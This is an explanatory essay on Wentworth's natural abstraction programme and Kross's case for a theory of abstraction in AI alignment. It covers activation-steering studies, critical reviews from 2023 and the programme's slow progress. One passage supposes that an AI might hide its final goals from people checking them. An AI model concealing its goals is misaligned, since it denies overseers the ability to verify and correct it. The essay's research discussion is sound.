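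Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment on Wentworth's 2024 post. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts to do with actions, and much less on "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, an AI without anything like human effort may have no concept of "easy to understand", and might instead sort things by which of its methods work on them. He counts human values as heavily reflective, since people care, for instance, about being happy or in pain and about having some control over their own futures.

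Another commenter replied that an AI which predicts people has to model what they care about, whatever its own mind is like. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. In the same way, a clear idea of people's values would help an AI predict their clumsy attempts to describe them. Wentworth later made a similar argument. He accepted that an AI would use such concepts very differently from people, but thought they might still be natural for predicting humans. He also said that he would first use a strong AI for hard science and engineering, which shouldn't need many reflective concepts.

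The reply is partly convincing, because an AI can know what people find funny without finding anything funny, much as a deaf person can learn which chords listeners find sad. But a model that predicts what people laugh at today may not determine what they would find funny after centuries of change, and the reader who raised the objection was worried about extending the concept in this way. An AI could also have the concept without anyone knowing how to make it the AI's goal.

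If the objection is right, it supports Kross's case for a wider theory. Natural latents describe what many parts of the world have in common, and they may never capture a concept whose boundary depends partly on human psychology. People would then have to describe love or humour to the AI through the human minds that produce them, and would need an account of abstraction that covers concepts the AI would use only to predict humans.

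## Whether the programme is needed and whether it is progressing

A theory that covered love and humour would be useful, but alignment may be possible without one. Engineers already change language models' behaviour without a general theory of abstraction. Even if alignment needs the theory, Wentworth's programme might not produce it in time, or at all.

### Steering without a theory

The easiest way to steer a language model is to prompt it, which means describing the wanted behaviour in words. Engineers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples, or use activation steering, which changes its internal activity while it runs. A common recipe is to record the network's activity on texts that involve a concept and on texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other. This "difference in means" gives a direction v. If h is the list of numbers describing the activity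 at one point in the network, the engineers replace it with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets how hard they push.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from Google. Prompting steered the models best, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at steering or at detecting whether a concept was present. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection.

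This counts against the view that people must understand a network's concepts before they can use them. Someone can write a prompt without knowing anything about the network's insides, because the model has learned from human writing what the words refer to. Of these methods, the sparse autoencoder comes closest to what Wentworth has in mind, because its users first try to list the network's own concepts, and it did badly. He could fairly answer that its users picked the wrong units. That would explain the failure, but it wouldn't show that a theory could find better units.

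Later work has complicated the ranking. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, in tests on two layers of Gemma-2-9B using material from several Stack Exchange forums. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) accept that activation steering often does worse than prompting and look for the reason. A prompt strongly changes the network's activity at some tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads) and barely affects others. Popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained simple models to imitate prompting by estimating a separate steering strength for each token. These models beat existing activation steering methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on AxBench.

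Steering also works much better for some concepts than for others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that a simple statistic largely predicts which. It measures how cleanly the network's activity on examples of a concept separates from its activity on other examples. The relationship held after they controlled for differences between layers and datasets. They didn't need a general account of abstraction to develop this small, specific theory of when one method works.

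The studies count against a broad version of Kross's claim, in which people need a theory before they can influence a mind through its concepts. They are much weaker evidence about final goals, which are what Kross means by steering. A prompt can make a model write like a villain, but the writing doesn't reveal the model's final goals, just as playing a villain doesn't reveal an actor's. A judge can check whether a concept is present in the model's text by reading it, but nobody has an equally direct way to check a final goal, especially in an AI that might hide it.

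### Whether today's methods will keep working

In the discussion under his 2024 progress report, Wentworth worried that findings about today's networks would lose their relevance. He imagined moving from a model that predicts text to a much larger one that in effect simulates a society of people talking. The relationship between the words and their effects on the world would then change a lot. An engineer might know how to make such a system mention bridges more often and still have no idea what the simulated society was planning.

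In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he argues more generally that engineering works best where people already understand the foundations. Trial and error alone usually does badly, because there are too many things to try without a theory to narrow them down.

History doesn't always fit this argument, because engineering sometimes comes before theory. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, and its successors gave Sadi Carnot something to theorise about when he published his theory of what limits such engines in 1824. Deep learning has also run well ahead of its theory. And engineers may do well in domains with solid theory partly because those domains are simple, which makes both the theory and the engineering easier. But an engineer whose boiler exploded could usually build another one. Wentworth's argument is strongest where people couldn't recover from the first failure, which is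 also where Kross's narrower premise applies.

Wentworth gives another argument in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that doesn't depend on the history. Developers fix whatever they can by trial and error, because this is how they build most technology anyway. Someone who wants to improve humanity's chances should therefore work on the problems that trial and error doesn't solve. This is a good reason for a few people to work on theory even if it probably won't be needed. It doesn't show that alignment needs the theory, since there may be few such problems, or narrower tools may solve them.

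The theory might also not be enough. Even if researchers could translate "what people value" perfectly into an AI's concepts, they would still have to make it the AI's goal, and a reader of the 2025 update thinks that minds don't have a slot where a goal can be written in. The reader imagines a clever person alone on an island for 50 years, with plenty of food, and asks what small change to the brain would keep that person working on one problem in number theory. The reader thinks the person would eventually wonder why they were bothering, and that removing the ability to ask such questions would probably also remove the ability to do the mathematics.

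Another reader replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, so the planning machinery must accept goals from outside, at least for a while. For example (not the reader's own), an honest person asked how to rob a bank can come up with a decent plan. The first reader accepted that this works over ten minutes or so, but not over decades, and became slightly more optimistic after some hours of looking for a way to do it. The dispute matters as much for Kross as for Wentworth, because a translation can't affect what a system does until someone can install it.

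### The two reviews of March 2023

Two months before Kross's essay, other alignment researchers published two detailed reviews of Wentworth's work. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote the longer one, which is the source of the rotating-gear example. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the other. He had pursued a similar idea there and had questioned Wentworth at length, including on a journey of about 36 hours.

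Both reviews object that the main theorems held only in infinite limits. The Telephone Theorem, for example, concerns information passed along a chain of steps. As the chain grows infinitely long, each piece of information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. If a signal lost 1% of its strength at each step, about 90% would be left after ten steps and about 0.004% after a thousand. In the limit the signal is lost, although someone ten steps away could still use it. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Soares complained that a theorem about infinitely many variables couldn't explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows.

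Wentworth agreed, and admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. His answer later that year was largely natural latents, which allow for small errors. The criticism was also serious for Kross's wider theory, because people and AI systems only ever discard information in finite situations.

A second criticism is that the definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Take two particles of equal mass on a line, and suppose their positions follow bell curves of equal width with a correlation of 0.9. Each position then gives about 1.2 bits of information about the other. Now describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance from one to the other, counted as negative when they swap sides. These two numbers are independent, so the shared information has gone. (The figures are illustrative, but the choice between these two descriptions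 comes from the review.)

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions, because things mostly affect what is near them, and that it makes no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of space. One reviewer was not convinced, because physicists do describe large collections of particles by their centre of mass. This is mainly a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which needs different minds to reach the same answer. Kross's wider theory could start from whatever division a particular AI uses, although someone would have to find out what that is.

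Soares's most damaging objection concerned the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The theorem starts from a small summary of some observations that keeps everything they reveal about a hidden quantity. If heights in a population follow a bell curve, for instance, the mean and variance of a sample are such a summary. The theorem shows that the probabilities then take a convenient mathematical form. Soares objected that this assumes the interesting part, because he wanted to know when and why small summaries exist and how to find them. Wentworth called this "a great big gap" and thanked him. Kross's theory has the same gap, since it is supposed to identify which information people can discard.

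Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly noted that no one had yet proved that different minds would learn the same abstractions, that abstractions come in separate units, or that they are low-dimensional. Wentworth had called the last claim "basically proven", but conceded that he had been overexcited. The first two gaps matter mostly for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The third also matters for the wider theory, because bounded minds can't use a summary that is nearly as large as the original.

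The reviewers questioned abstraction's relevance to alignment by comparing it to measure theory, the branch of mathematics that makes probability rigorous, since people can do a great deal of useful probability without it. Like the Newton example, this is an objection to the wider claim that alignment needs a theory at all. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect outsiders to see the need yet, and that people would have to try the underlying problems and fail repeatedly before they saw it. He may be right, but his answer is of little use to a funder.

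The reviewers and Wentworth also disagreed about interpretability. The reviewers thought researchers could work out what a network's activity means by following how it transforms inputs that people already understand. Wentworth replied that a neural network is a circuit with known inputs, so if this method were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He thinks the method has worked only on small, simple circuits, such as those that detect edges in pictures. If the reviewers are right, Kross's case for a general theory is also weaker, because researchers could translate an AI's concepts a few at a time.

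The criticisms of method are about how Wentworth works and don't address Kross's claim about what alignment needs. The reviewers wanted more precise statements, more use of existing research and, above all, more experiments. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as an empirical claim, and three times in 2021 he had sounded optimistic about testing it soon, but there had still been no major test. He answered that he had run some simple checks on small image networks, and that he was trying to find the right ideas quickly rather than defend them. He thought that formalising an idea too early often means formalising the wrong one.

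Soares was harsher about Wentworth's presentation and felt that he regularly claimed more than his mathematics supported. A commenter who had often asked Wentworth about his progress disagreed, and remembered him describing the mathematics as tentative. Wentworth said that his conversations with Soares took place when his estimate of how widely his results applied was at a peak.

Yet Soares was enthusiastic about the general direction. He expected there to be a great many natural abstractions once the definition was loose enough to include windows, and thought that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which ones it used. That would weaken the hypothesis but support Kross's argument, since people would need a theory to deal with the differences between minds. One commenter on Soares's review moved towards his view of Wentworth's results, but thought that abstractions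 that weren't necessarily natural would still deserve a lot of attention. Kross takes much the same position.

### Progress since the reviews

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell tried to turn natural latents into a product. They looked for natural latents inside a standard image-generating network, hoping that users could edit a picture by changing them, ideally moving one person's head and leaving everything else alone. They tried the quickest and crudest option at every stage, expecting to learn something even if the project failed. After three to four months it didn't work very well, and they had learned little from it. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". They also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluids, but had no notable results by the end of 2024.

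One failed prototype built in a hurry is weak evidence against a theory. The lack of useful feedback is more worrying, because Wentworth wanted a product so that users could show him where the theory was wrong. He chose image networks because text is already a human description of the world, and he wants to see how a network represents physical things. That choice makes sense scientifically, but a further step is needed before the theory can help anyone steer a language model.

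By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that alignment researchers would soon settle on a shared framework and speed up, and he put the probability of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was plausible because working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his own productivity.

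In the 2025 update, Wentworth described natural latents as a major foothold and said that the main task was to find the next one. Some of the 2023 criticisms had lost force by then, because natural latents tolerated errors and could to some extent divide a large summary into parts, such as the wires and transistors of a circuit. But Chan, Lang and Jenner had also complained that the theory covered what information a mind keeps and not how it represents that information. Wentworth had agreed in 2023 and said this was already his main focus. Nearly three years later, he still listed which representations are natural as an open problem. He also had no general account of the laws that connect high-level quantities, as the gas laws connect pressure and temperature.

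Another of his open problems is why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines. A reader suggested that it's because people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need more arrows than anyone could follow. If this is right, part of the answer concerns the limits of human minds, which Kross's argument starts from and a theory of physical systems alone wouldn't cover.

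Wentworth knew even less about how networks come to represent the world. He expects to need something like singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. A reader objected that the standard version describes an ideal learner that considers every solution, while real networks improve by small local steps. By the reader's rough estimate, a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place takes about e^(1000c) steps to find, where c depends on the training method. If the network can learn it in blocks of 50, each block takes about e^(50c) steps. With c = 0.1, chosen for illustration, finding the whole solution at once takes about 10⁴³ steps, while learning all 20 blocks takes roughly 3,000. So a network may never learn a useful concept if no series of small improvements leads to it. Kross's wider theory would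 also have to account for this if people are to use it to predict AI systems.

Some readers doubted that there is a single theory to find. One compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. The objection applies to Kross at least as much as to Wentworth, because a theory that also covers unnatural concepts has more to explain. It is a reason to expect many partial theories before a complete one, though it isn't decisive, since economists have found general principles that help without amounting to a formula.

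Shallow Review estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers were working on natural abstractions, and named Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat. Its list of results includes work from outside Wentworth's programme, such as Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called condensation, and a theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues about causes at different levels of abstraction. One of the 2023 reviewers later had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less than before. The reviewer guessed that this was partly because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentoring junior researchers through the training programme MATS, and partly because newer areas of safety research had drawn attention away.

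Kross was already worried about the pace when writing the essay, noting that several months passed between Wentworth's semi-formal results and formal proofs of some of them, and warning that anyone who expects dangerous AI soon should find this frightening. Chan, Lang and Jenner formalised two of the theorems about a year and a half after the semi-formal versions. Kross also found it hopeful that other alignment research seemed to be converging on similar ideas and might bring quick breakthroughs. Eisenstat and Garrabrant's work fits the hope of convergence better than the hope of quick breakthroughs.

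How much the pace matters depends on how much time is left. At the end of 2024, Wentworth's best guess was that the excitement about reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 was overblown. If so, he expected another AI winter within about a year, and perhaps ten years before AI could improve itself across the board. The winter didn't come. If the excitement was justified, he expected AI to reach that point in two to three years, between December 2026 and December 2027. People would then probably have to hand much of the remaining alignment research to AI systems, and he thought the main limit would be people's ability to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. Even an unfinished theory of abstraction could help them do that.
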